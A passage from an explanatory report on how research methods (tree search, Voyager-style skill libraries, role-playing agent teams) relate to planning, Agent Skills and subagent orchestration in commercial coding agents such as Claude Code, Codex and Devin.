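where *V*(*s*) is the average value of state *s* so far, *N*(*s*) and *N*(*p*) count the visits to it and to its parent, and *w* sets how much the search favours neglected branches. Say the parent has had ten visits and *w* is 1. A branch with eight visits and an average of 0.6 gets 1.14, while one with two visits and an average of 0.4 gets 1.47. The search takes the weaker-looking branch because it knows so little about it.

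On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly with ReAct, 38% with the best of 50 ReAct attempts and 63% with LATS. But the agent received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was right, unrealistic help that Reflexion also had. On HumanEval, where the agent relied on tests the model wrote itself, GPT-4 scored 92.7% with LATS and 91.0% with Reflexion, a difference of about three problems.

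LATS also takes a lot of computation. A successful search on HotpotQA used about 173,000 tokens on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 to 200 iterations as an example of a search budget. If each iteration tries five actions, and each action takes one model call to propose and another to score, 50 iterations take 500 calls, not counting the continuations in step 4.

### Handing the problem to a planner

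*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) left the search to a classical planner. Such planners read PDDL, a formal language that splits a problem into two files. The domain file contains the rules, for example that a robot can pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The problem file lists the objects, the starting arrangement and the goal. In LLM+P, a human expert writes the domain file once. The language model turns the user's request into a problem file, the planner solves it, and the model translates the solution back into ordinary language.

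In one demonstration, a home robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. Under GPT-4's own plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, at a travel cost of 31. The planner had the robot put the bottle down on the way, throw away the can and pick the bottle up again, which reduced the travel cost to 22.

Liu and colleagues tested seven planning domains with 20 tasks each. In Blocksworld, where a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, LLM+P solved 90% of the tasks. GPT-4 alone produced a working plan for 30%, and Tree of Thoughts, which usually hit the 200-second time limit, did so for 5%. But LLM+P solved none of the tasks in Floortile, a floor-painting domain where the model's files left out facts such as which tiles were connected. Without a sample problem file, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL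 Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models and found that some could help write such files.

### Outside verifiers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that using a model only as a translator wasted its knowledge, but that a model couldn't be trusted to check its own plans. When GPT-4 tried to colour graphs so that no two connected points matched, it was as bad at checking colourings as at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it passed over correct colourings.

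In one proposal, the model suggests a complete plan and outside programs check it. Some checkers enforce strict requirements, such as a budget, and send their objections back to the model so it can try again. Others judge softer qualities, such as style, and can be language models themselves. With a program that validates PDDL plans as the checker, the success rate in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. On a travel-planning benchmark, checkers improved results about sixfold over the 0.7% that the best earlier methods achieved with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the score was still low.

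The claim in the paper's title that LLMs "can't plan" is out of date. The paper's best Blocksworld score for a model working alone was 59.3%, from Claude 3 Opus, which solved none of the same problems when the names were disguised. Later in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that an early version of o1 solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. In late 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found GPT-5 competitive with LAMA, a strong classical planner, on standard domains, though it too did worse with disguised names. The main reason to use an outside verifier now is that it can guarantee a plan obeys the rules.

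The proposal resembles what coding agents already do. Kambhampati and colleagues count unit tests among the strict checkers and say that automated programming, which has no ready-made solver, has kept to this approach. As with Reflexion, the resemblance isn't evidence that coding agents took their method from the proposal.

### What everyday work seldom supplies

Each method depends on something that a puzzle provides and an ordinary task often doesn't.

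| Method | What it needs | Where that is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | A useful score for a partial solution | A half-finished redesign of a program, which may fail every test until the last edit |
| LATS | A useful score, and a way back to earlier states | A sent email or a completed payment |
| LLM+P | Complete formal rules and an exact goal | A request to make a website "feel more modern" |
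| Outside verifiers | A program that checks each strict requirement | A research report whose conclusions must be sound |

Cost alone doesn't explain the low uptake of tree search well. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on 2024 mathematics competitions and used more than 18,000 on the hardest. Tree search used 5,500 on the Game of 24. The problems differ, but people will pay for thousands of tokens of reasoning when they get better answers. Cost was a bigger obstacle in 2023, when GPT-4 was expensive and tree search improved scores by only a few points on many tasks.

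Unreliable scoring is a better-supported explanation. Yao and colleagues also tested their method on 20 small crosswords, where the model abandoned a branch if it judged any remaining clue impossible. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct grids because it didn't recognise rare words, such as "agend". Without this pruning, the search reached the correct solution in four games, including three that the pruned search couldn't solve. But scores were lower overall without pruning, so even a faulty evaluator was better than none. Zhou and colleagues found that LATS also depended on the model's scores. Removing them lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 63% to 37%.

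The need to undo actions is a weaker explanation for why tree search did not become standard in coding agents than in agents that shop or send messages. Zhou and colleagues point out that a scaffold can often return to an earlier state by restoring the earlier text. This works for looking things up in Wikipedia. Code takes more effort because the scaffold must also restore the files, but developers have built tools that do this.

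Reasoning models further weakened the case for tree search. R1 learned to check its steps, backtrack and try other approaches within one chain, so it can use what it finds on a failed path in the next one, which isn't possible across independent attempts. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o averaged 9.3% with one attempt and reached only 13.4% by taking the most common of 64 answers, while R1 averaged 79.8% with one attempt. Part of that gap comes from R1's training in mathematics, so it doesn't measure the value of backtracking alone. Reasoning models also can't explain why products released before o1 in September 2024 didn't use tree search, for which price and poor scoring are more likely reasons.

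### DeepSeek's failed search

DeepSeek tried to use tree search in training before it settled on the simpler method behind R1. Its researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into tagged steps, then used Monte Carlo tree search to look for solutions, guided by a separate value model that estimated how promising each partial answer was. They trained both models on the answers found and repeated the process, hoping the models would improve each other, as happened with AlphaGo.

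The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes two obstacles to using tree search with a language model. The first is that a chess position allows a few dozen moves, but a model can continue a text in vastly more ways. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, but the search sometimes got stuck on answers that were better than similar ones without being the best available. The second is that the value model, which scores partial answers, guided every step, so its mistakes affected everything the search produced. Training it to judge small steps proved difficult.

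This first-hand evidence from a leading developer fits the scoring explanation well, but it comes from one attempt at repeated self-improvement. DeepSeek writes that the failure doesn't show the approach can't work, and that tree search can still improve answers when a good value model already exists. R1 itself left room for improvement, since at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90% of the AIME problems.

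### Where search survived

Two of the 13 coding agents that Rombaut studied search a tree of actions. Moatless Tools runs full Monte Carlo tree search, with rewards from −100 to +100. It keeps file changes in memory, not on disk, so it can quickly return to any earlier point. DARS-Agent generates alternatives at certain actions, such as edits, and has a model pick one. To return to an earlier point, it resets its isolated computing environment and replays every action that led to that point.

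Neither Moatless Tools nor DARS-Agent is widely used, judging by GitHub stars. They had about 600 and 70 respectively, compared with 72,000 for Codex. The difficulty of adding search to an agent can't be the whole reason, since developers can switch Moatless Tools between a plain loop and tree search without changing the agent's code.

Running several attempts in parallel is a simpler form of search that did reach products. Agentless, one of Rombaut's research systems, generates 20 separate fixes by default and chooses one by majority vote. In 2025, OpenAI gave Codex users an option to run several attempts at one task and choose among the results. Each attempt can work on its own copy of the files, so nothing needs undoing, and the user judges only finished work.

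If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five attempts raise a 20% chance to 67%, but they can add at most ten percentage points to a 90% chance. Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so real gains are smaller. As models improve, parallel attempts add less on routine work, and more of their value comes from tasks that a single attempt usually fails.

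Search has done best where a program can score every candidate. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a model write candidate programs and an outside evaluator test them. Kambhampati and colleagues cite it as close in spirit to their proposal. AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to modify programs, runs and scores the results, and builds on the best ones. It has found improved algorithms and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres. Its search is evolutionary and doesn't follow the design of Tree of Thoughts. A bad candidate wastes only the computing time needed to test it, and testing thousands is worthwhile because one good algorithm may be useful for years.

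Search can also take place during training. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) started with a mathematical reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters that averaged 61.70% on six benchmarks. It ran tree search on problems the model usually failed and trained the model on the paths found. A program checked the final answers, so the method didn't need a separate value model like DeepSeek's. The score rose to 62.95% after 330 hours of processor time, while 1,883 hours of further ordinary training raised it to only 62.02%. But the gain was just over one point on a small model, and the first, simplest version of the method lowered the score to 60.27%.

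A model trained with search can answer in a single chain of reasoning, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have used search in training without leaving any sign of it in their agents' scaffolds.

### To-do lists and plan modes

Commercial agents mostly plan with a written list. Codex has its update_plan tool, and Claude Code has kept similar to-do lists. In the login repair, the steps might be to run the tests, find the mismatch, edit auth.ts and run the tests again. The list keeps the remaining steps in recent context during a long session, when the original request may be tens of thousands of tokens back.

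In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the relevant files and proposes a plan, but it doesn't edit anything until the user approves. The user acts as the evaluator and can apply standards that nobody has written down. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because there are no edits to undo.

These features use one plan at a time, without scoring it or guaranteeing that it will work. They are closer to Plan-and-Solve, a 2023 prompting method in which a model writes a plan and then follows it. Barbaste and colleagues describe this method as a simpler precursor of tree search. No documentation shows that either product's to-do list derives from Plan-and-Solve. Programmers kept to-do lists long before language models existed, and that alone could have given the companies the idea.

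## Did Minecraft skill libraries lead to the skills in commercial agents?

An agent can reuse a skill in later tasks, unlike a to-do list, which is for one task. Voyager, the 2023 Minecraft agent, built up its skills by writing, testing and saving its own programs. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a feature called Agent Skills, and most of the coding agents covered here now have something similar. Like Voyager, they keep a library of procedures outside the model. But Anthropic doesn't credit Voyager in its announcements, and most skills that developers add to their projects are plain written instructions rather than programs.

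### How Voyager built its library

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools, with no set goal. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave GPT-4 the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 couldn't see the screen. It received a text description of the player's belongings, health and surroundings, and it acted by writing JavaScript functions. Its weights never changed, so anything it learned had to be in the prompt or in the library. The agent worked in a cycle:

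1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's situation and past results, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. It writes a function for the task, with up to five relevant skills from the library in its prompt.
3. The game runs the function and returns feedback, for example that the player needs two more planks, along with any error messages. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", an error showed that no such item exists, and it switched to a wooden axe.
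4. A second GPT-4 judges whether the player has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
5. If the task is complete, the scaffold stores the function with a short description of what it does.

Voyager finds old skills using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The scaffold computes an embedding for each description in the library. For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a rough plan, and the scaffold retrieves the five skills whose descriptions are closest in meaning to that plan and the latest feedback. New functions can call old ones, so simple skills become parts of complicated ones.

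Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. ReAct and Reflexion didn't even make a wooden tool. Both were at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues had to adapt them from text tasks and neither had a component for choosing suitable goals.

### Voyager without the library

Wang and colleagues ran a better test of the library by removing it and leaving the rest of Voyager unchanged. They also gave Voyager's finished library to AutoGPT, a popular agent that splits goals into smaller ones. The last column below combines three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, where the player started with nothing.

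| Agent | Iron tools | Diamond tools | Tasks in a new world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 of 3 runs, after 21 rounds on average | 1 of 3 runs | 12 of 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 3 of 3 runs, after 29 rounds | 0 of 3 runs | 11 of 12 |
| AutoGPT | 3 of 3 runs, after 135 rounds | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | not tested | not tested | 4 of 12 |

The skill library mostly saved time. Without it, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly, but later tended to stop finding new items. It still completed nearly every task in the new world, but each one took 6 to 17 more rounds on average. The single diamond tool is weak evidence because there were only three runs.

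Other parts of Voyager seem to have mattered more than its skill library. Proposing tasks at random cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing the second GPT-4's check cut it by 73%. Still, AutoGPT's improvement from 0 to 4 shows that one agent could use skills another had written.

### A PDF skill from discovery to use

Anthropic announced Agent Skills on October 16, 2025. A skill in this format is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which begins with the skill's name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and further documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses the example of a skill for PDF files. Claude could already understand PDFs well but had limited ability to change them, for instance to fill in a form. With the skill installed, the job goes like this:

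1. At the start of the session, the scaffold puts the name and description of every installed skill in the prompt.
2. The user asks for help with a PDF form. Claude judges that the PDF skill is relevant and makes a tool call to read its SKILL.md.
3. That file refers to another one, forms.md, which covers form-filling. Claude reads it too.
4. Claude can run a Python script from the folder that lists the form's fields. Neither the script nor the PDF has to go into the context window.
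5. Claude carries out the request using what it has read.

Anthropic calls this gradual loading "progressive disclosure". Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) puts a name and description at about 50 tokens and a full SKILL.md at about 500. With *N* skills installed and *m* in use, the agent loads roughly 50*N* + 500*m* tokens, plus any extra documents. A hundred installed skills would take about 5,500 tokens with one in use and 55,000 with all of them loaded in full.

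Voyager's search scales better because it adds at most five skills to the prompt, however many are in the library. At 50 tokens each, the names and descriptions of 10,000 installed skills would take up half a million tokens before the agent had done anything. Codex deals with this by capping the space for them, according to Barbaste and colleagues. An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that the model chooses the skill using all the information it has about the task, so a good match doesn't have to be worded like the request.

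### How close is the resemblance?

| | Voyager | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Author | GPT-4 | Usually a person, sometimes with Claude's help |
| Form | A JavaScript function | Written instructions, with optional scripts and documents |
| Testing | The game runs the function, and a second GPT-4 checks the result | The format requires none, though Anthropic recommends trying skills on representative tasks |
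| Retrieval | The scaffold finds the five closest descriptions | The model reads every description and opens what it needs |
| Reuse | Later functions call earlier ones, in the same game | Agents apply the instructions in other projects and other companies' products |

Voyager's skill library and the skills in commercial agents both store procedures outside the model and use short descriptions to find them. They differ most in who writes the procedures and whether they are tested. Voyager's library contains only programs that GPT-4 judged to have worked, whereas a person can write a SKILL.md file and install it without trying it.

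Neither of Anthropic's two articles credits Voyager or any other research paper. The launch post compares a skill to an onboarding guide for a new employee and describes its three authors only as people "who all really like folders". In the second article, from January 2026, Anthropic explains that Claude had general ability but often lacked the expertise for a particular job. Its staff kept seeing Claude write the same script to apply the company's style to slides, so they asked it to save the script as a tool for itself. This sounds a lot like Voyager, except that people noticed the repetition and decided what to keep.

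The same article calls one layer of an agent's architecture the "skills library", almost the same term as Voyager's "skill library". This is weak evidence of a connection, because programmers have long called any collection of reusable code a library. Anthropic's engineers may well have known the Voyager paper, but they could also have got the idea for skills from CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's file of standing instructions, since splitting a long file into parts that load on demand is a fairly obvious next step.

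Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) connect Agent Skills to Voyager in *SkillsBench*, which lists Voyager among earlier work on giving agents procedures. But they didn't design Agent Skills, so the citation can't establish where Anthropic got the idea. *SkillsBench* also cites a 1999 paper by Sutton, Precup and Singh on reinforcement learning with actions that extend over many steps, which shows that researchers were studying reusable behaviours long before Voyager. The evidence supports a partial resemblance between Agent Skills and Voyager, but doesn't show that one came from the other.

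### Common in products, rarer in projects

It's much easier to trace how the format spread from Anthropic to other companies. Anthropic made it an open standard on December 18, 2025. By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues found SKILL.md skills in nine of the 11 systems they studied, all except Aider and mini-swe-agent. Slightly fewer, eight, supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Of the nine systems with skills, eight load only the skills' names and descriptions at first. Google's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for Gemini CLI's version, uses Anthropic's term for this, "progressive disclosure".

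OpenCode also searches the folders where Claude Code keeps its skills, so a skill installed for Claude Code works in OpenCode. Companies that build agents for their own staff have copied the feature. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer at Imprint recalls doubting at first that Anthropic's skills solved a real problem, then adding them to the company's agent. These cases are well documented, but the skills in them came from a commercial product and its published format rather than from Minecraft skill libraries.

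Far fewer software projects include skills of their own. For *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) searched established open-source projects on GitHub in February 2026. Of the 2,853 repositories (project folders) with files for configuring a coding agent, only 158, or 5.5%, contained skills, and half of those had just one or two. Of the 601 skills found, 514 had no folders of scripts, references or other resources, and only 47 had a scripts folder. A typical skill in these projects is therefore a page of advice rather than an executable function like Voyager's.

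Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) found more use in a larger collection from March. In *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, they report skills in 17.1% of the repositories set up for Claude Code. The two samples were filtered differently, so the difference isn't a clean measure of growth. Both also miss skills that come with a product or that developers keep in their personal folders, which may partly explain why the June study of Codex users found a higher figure, 26.6%.

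Li and colleagues counted about two million installable skills in public repositories, marketplaces and partner collections, up from 37,000 in January 2026. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the true number is lower. A published skill may also have no users.

### Agents that write their own skills

Voyager's most distinctive feature, the agent's ability to add skills to its own library, has started to appear in products. Anthropic said in the launch post that it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. In the meantime, it suggested that users ask Claude to record successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill.

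Hermes already does this without being asked. Nous Research's *Skills System*, its official documentation, explains that the agent can modify or delete any skill in its main folder. *Skills System* also lists the occasions for writing a new one:

- Hermes completes a complex task with at least five tool calls.
- It finds a way past errors or dead ends.
- The user corrects its approach.
- It discovers a workflow that isn't obvious.

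A skill that Hermes writes for itself is much closer to Voyager's than a handwritten skill is, because the agent turns its own experience into a procedure and loads it for similar tasks. But the check is looser. Voyager keeps the exact program that worked in the game, while Hermes can save a written account of what it did, which may leave out a necessary step or include one that made no difference.

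Nous Research warns that saved skills in Hermes can build up into dozens of narrow near-duplicates, a problem that Wang and colleagues didn't report in Voyager. The near-duplicates waste tokens and clutter the list that the model chooses from, so a background process called the curator archives unused skills instead of deleting them.

Google is more cautious with Gemini CLI. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that looks through past sessions for repeated procedures and drafts SKILL.md files. It considers only sessions with at least ten user messages that have been idle for three hours. The drafts go to the review inbox mentioned earlier. Google tests whether a proposed change to an existing skill can be applied, but the user has to judge whether the skill gives good advice.

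### Do skills written by models help?

SkillsBench compares agents with and without skills. Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and estimated that 81 of them would take a human specialist at least an hour. A program checks each result. Human contributors supplied the skills, which had to contain general expertise rather than the answer to a particular task. The task instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to find the right one itself.

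The tests covered 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts at each task in each condition. The supplied skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

Three combinations had another condition, in which the agent first wrote its own skills using Anthropic's skill-creator, then attempted the task with only those. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the last column calculated from the reported differences.

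| Agent | No skills | Supplied skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | 34.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined records of the attempts and found three causes. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written. Writing them also took effort away from the task, and some contained mistakes stated with confidence.

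The measured gain from supplied skills probably overstates the gain in everyday work. Reviewers rejected tasks on which the conditions made no measurable difference, which would tend to remove tasks where skills don't help. The supplied skills also made the prompt longer, and the researchers didn't test irrelevant text of the same length as a control. The gain was 11.6 points in software engineering, the main use of commercial agents, and 28.8 in natural science. Short, focused skills helped far more than comprehensive documentation, which added only 0.7 points. Agents did worse with skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks.

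Scores from other versions of SkillsBench shouldn't be mixed with these. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) describes a version with 86 tasks and seven combinations of agent and model. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have changed.

The poor results for self-written skills are evidence against asking a model to write down expertise it may not have. They're weaker evidence against Voyager's method, because Voyager saved a skill only after completing a task, while the agents in SkillsBench wrote theirs beforehand. Those agents also wrote skills for a single task, so they couldn't spread the tokens used for writing across later tasks. If writing a skill takes *c* tokens and each later use saves *s*, the skill saves tokens overall only after more than *c*/*s* uses.

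A fairer test of what Hermes does would let an agent finish one task, save what worked and then try related tasks. SkillCraft, another 2026 benchmark, comes closer, with 126 tasks in which agents store successful sequences of tool calls for reuse. Voyager's results in a new world are encouraging, but every Minecraft world has the same rules, whereas a procedure that worked in one company's software may fail in another's.

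## Did role-playing agent teams shape today's orchestrators and subagents?

The role-playing teams of 2023 divided a task among several agents and gave each one a job, such as programmer or reviewer. Commercial agents now divide tasks too, but usually through an orchestrator that gives each subagent a limited piece of work and collects the results. Microsoft's agent software has a documented link to the 2023 research. Claude Code and Codex only partly resemble that research, and there is better evidence that coding products copied one another than that they copied the research.

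### Companies made of agents

A person using a chatbot has to keep telling it what to do next. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, gave that job to a second agent. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), which reuses CAMEL's prompts, describes the procedure:

1. A person picks two roles that suit the task. For a program that trades shares, these could be a stock trader and a Python programmer.
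2. If the request is vague, another agent makes it more specific.
3. The trader, playing the user, gives instructions, and the programmer carries them out until the task is finished.

CAMEL's "inception prompts" give each agent its role, the task and the rules of the conversation. Without these rules, two chat models talking to each other tend to swap roles, repeat instructions or send empty replies.

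*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adopted CAMEL's inception prompts for a simulated software company that works through design, coding and testing. Each subtask has an instructor and an assistant, for example a reviewer and a programmer, who talk until they agree. The assistant can ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. ChatDev then passes on only the agreed solution, because the full conversations would overload the context window.

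*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of the conversation with documents. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager assigns the work, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer tests it. The agents put their documents in a shared pool, and each reads the ones its role needs.

In ChatDev's main test, 88% of its programs ran, compared with 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single agent that wrote the software in one step. The difference may not be due to teamwork, because GPT-Engineer also lacked ChatDev's rounds of review and testing. MetaGPT scored 41% in the same test. But when Hong and colleagues, who built MetaGPT, compared the two systems on seven tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.75 out of 4 for working code and ChatDev scored 2.25. Each group found its own system well ahead, using different tasks and measures, so it's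 hard to trust either ranking.

Hong and colleagues also tried removing roles. The engineer alone scored 1 out of 4, the engineer and product manager scored 2, and four roles together scored 4, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. They used only two tasks. Removing a role also removed the document it wrote, so a single agent that wrote requirements and a design before coding might have done just as well.

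AutoGen, which Wu, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and several universities published in August 2023, left the roles to developers. Its agents can use a model, a tool, a person's input or a mixture of these, and the developer programs which agents talk to each other and when the conversation ends. In a common arrangement, one agent writes code and a second runs it and replies with the output. The second agent doesn't need a model. Without one, the conversation is an ordinary agent loop in which the scaffold runs the code and returns the output as a message from the second agent.

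### A bounded task and a separate context

In most current products, an orchestrator starts a subagent with a tool call that contains a written brief. The scaffold runs a separate agent loop for the subagent and returns its final message to the orchestrator as the tool's result. The orchestrator doesn't have to read the searches, failed attempts and long files that led to that message. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns 1,000 to 2,000.

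Anthropic announced a feature called Research in *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) that April, and explained its design two months later in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. One of its test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The system handles such a question like this:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to memory, in case the plan drops out of its context window, which holds 200,000 tokens.
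2. It splits the companies into groups and writes a brief for each subagent, with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
3. Three to five subagents search at the same time, and each can use several tools at once.
4. The subagents send back their findings, and the lead agent combines them or orders more research.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the findings and adds the sources.

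The index has roughly 70 such companies. If reading about each board takes 5,000 tokens, one agent would collect 350,000 tokens and overflow its context window. Five subagents would collect 70,000 each, and if each returned 2,000 tokens, the lead agent would receive 10,000. In Anthropic's test, a single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed to find the answer, while the multi-agent system found it.

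Anthropic's main result, quoted by Willison (2025), was that Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Willison had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read Anthropic's article.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* (2025) reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from reading more. But dividing the work lets the system read that much, since a single agent would run out of context.

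Anthropic also had to use prompts to correct problems with delegation. Early agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with updates.

Research has little in common with a simulated company. Apart from the citation agent, its workers differ by subtask rather than profession, and the lead agent decides how to divide the work during the run. Research most resembles the 2023 teams in how its agents share information. Like ChatDev's agents, they pass on results without the conversation behind them, and for the same reason.

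### Claude Code and Codex compared

Coding products use the same basic design. Rombaut noticed that delegation to subagents was becoming an ordinary tool in open-source coding agents, and Barbaste and colleagues found some form of multi-agent work in nine of the 11 systems they studied. The table uses their reading of the Claude Code copy from March 2026 and the Codex source from July.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
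|---|---|---|
| What the subagent starts with | The parent's standing prompt, word for word, and its own copy of the record of files read | All of the parent's conversation, the last few turns, or none of it |
| Built-in types | Include Explore, Plan and a verification agent | Explorer and worker |
| Further delegation | Subagents can start subagents | The same, with the depth tracked |
| Communication | The result, plus notifications to the parent | Labelled messages, including follow-up instructions |
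| Larger jobs | A lead agent directs workers through research, synthesis, implementation and verification | One subagent for each row of a data file, all returning results in the same format |

Some of these differences are meant to reduce computing costs. Claude Code copies the standing prompt exactly so that Anthropic's servers can reuse earlier computation. Codex leaves tool calls and reasoning out of the history it passes on, which keeps the subagent's context short.

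Both products have roles, but these mainly determine what a subagent is for and which tools it may use. Claude Code's Explore agent, for example, searches a project quickly and doesn't need to act like a colleague. Claude Code's four phases look more like ChatDev's sequence of design, coding and testing. But Qian and colleagues took their phases from the waterfall model, a much older way of organising software projects. Anthropic's engineers could have drawn on the same tradition without reading about ChatDev.

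### Convergence or copying?

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that developers arrived at this design independently, and call its spread "strong evidence of convergent evolution". The differences in the table give this conclusion some support, because if OpenAI had simply copied Claude Code's subagents, the two systems would probably pass on context in more similar ways.

Their own findings weaken the word "independently", however, because the nine products' developers read one another's code. OpenHands has a delegation tool that they describe as conspicuously like Claude Code's, down to inputs such as the subagent's type and a short description of the task. Codex can import Claude Code sessions, and the two products share hook names such as "SubagentStart" and "SubagentStop". Hermes modelled its orchestrator prompt on OpenClaw's.

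The conclusion also depends on a very broad definition, since Barbaste and colleagues count any arrangement in which a parent agent starts workers. Programmers were dividing jobs among worker programs long before language models, so several companies could easily have had the idea on their own and then copied the details from each other. That could have happened without anyone using CAMEL, ChatDev or MetaGPT, and none of the 11 systems imports AutoGen.

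Microsoft is the exception. In November 2024, its researchers released Magentic-One, built on AutoGen. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs four other agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The orchestrator keeps one record of the facts and the plan, and another of progress. After each step, it checks whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself and which agent should act next. It revises the plan if work stalls. In October 2025, Microsoft introduced Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another of its libraries. Agent Framework included Magentic-One's orchestration as a ready-made option.

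Software that Microsoft supports for business customers descends from a 2023 paper, and the link is documented. Along the way, the design moved from free conversation between agents towards a central orchestrator. But this is poor evidence that publication sped anything up, because Microsoft's researchers could have passed the design to the company's product teams without publishing it.

### Cognition's objection

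In June 2025, while Anthropic was preparing its article, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". He advised sharing full records of agents' work, not just individual messages (see *Cognition / Devin*). His other main point was that every action contains unstated decisions, and that agents working separately will make conflicting ones.

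In jxnl.co's interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gave the example of an orchestrator that asks one subagent for the background of a clone of Flappy Bird, a simple mobile game, and another for the bird. The first produces scenery that looks like a Mario game, and the second produces a bird from a different game. Giving both subagents the whole conversation would help, but they still couldn't see what the other was deciding.

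The login repair could fail in the same way if one subagent changed auth.ts to expect milliseconds while another changed the tests to supply seconds. Either edit alone would fix the mismatch, but together they would recreate it in reverse.

Yan preferred a single agent working in sequence, with a specially trained model to condense its history when it grew too long. He made an exception for subagents that only read, and said that Claude Code and OpenCode limited their subagents to reading. In the leaked March 2026 version of Claude Code, however, workers under a lead agent can edit files. They can also switch to a separate working copy of the project, which keeps simultaneous edits apart until someone combines them.

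Cosine, a competing company, replied in *You Should Build Multi-Agents* that an orchestrator can hold the overall context and that the Flappy Bird example was a straw man. An orchestrator could specify the art style in both briefs, but it's harder to specify every small decision in a large program, which was Yan's broader point.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) found more agreement between Cognition and Anthropic than the titles of their articles suggested. Agents that mainly read are easier to combine than agents that write, because two summaries can conflict without breaking anything. Anthropic had warned that most coding involves fewer tasks that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time.

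Cognition changed its position in April 2026, when Yan wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems works. In these systems, several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that in Cognition's version, a separate agent reviews the code Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), about 58% of them severe.

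The reviewer starts without the first agent's context, which goes against Yan's earlier advice to share everything. Cognition thinks this helps because models reason less well over a long history, and because a reviewer who hasn't seen the instructions is freer to question them. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's request to decide which reported bugs to fix.

This pair is closer to ChatDev's programmer and reviewer than anything in Anthropic's Research is. There's no sign that Cognition took the idea from ChatDev, and programmers have reviewed each other's code for decades. Cognition also rejects prompts that tell a model it's a senior engineer, so any value it finds in a second agent comes from the fresh context, not from the role.

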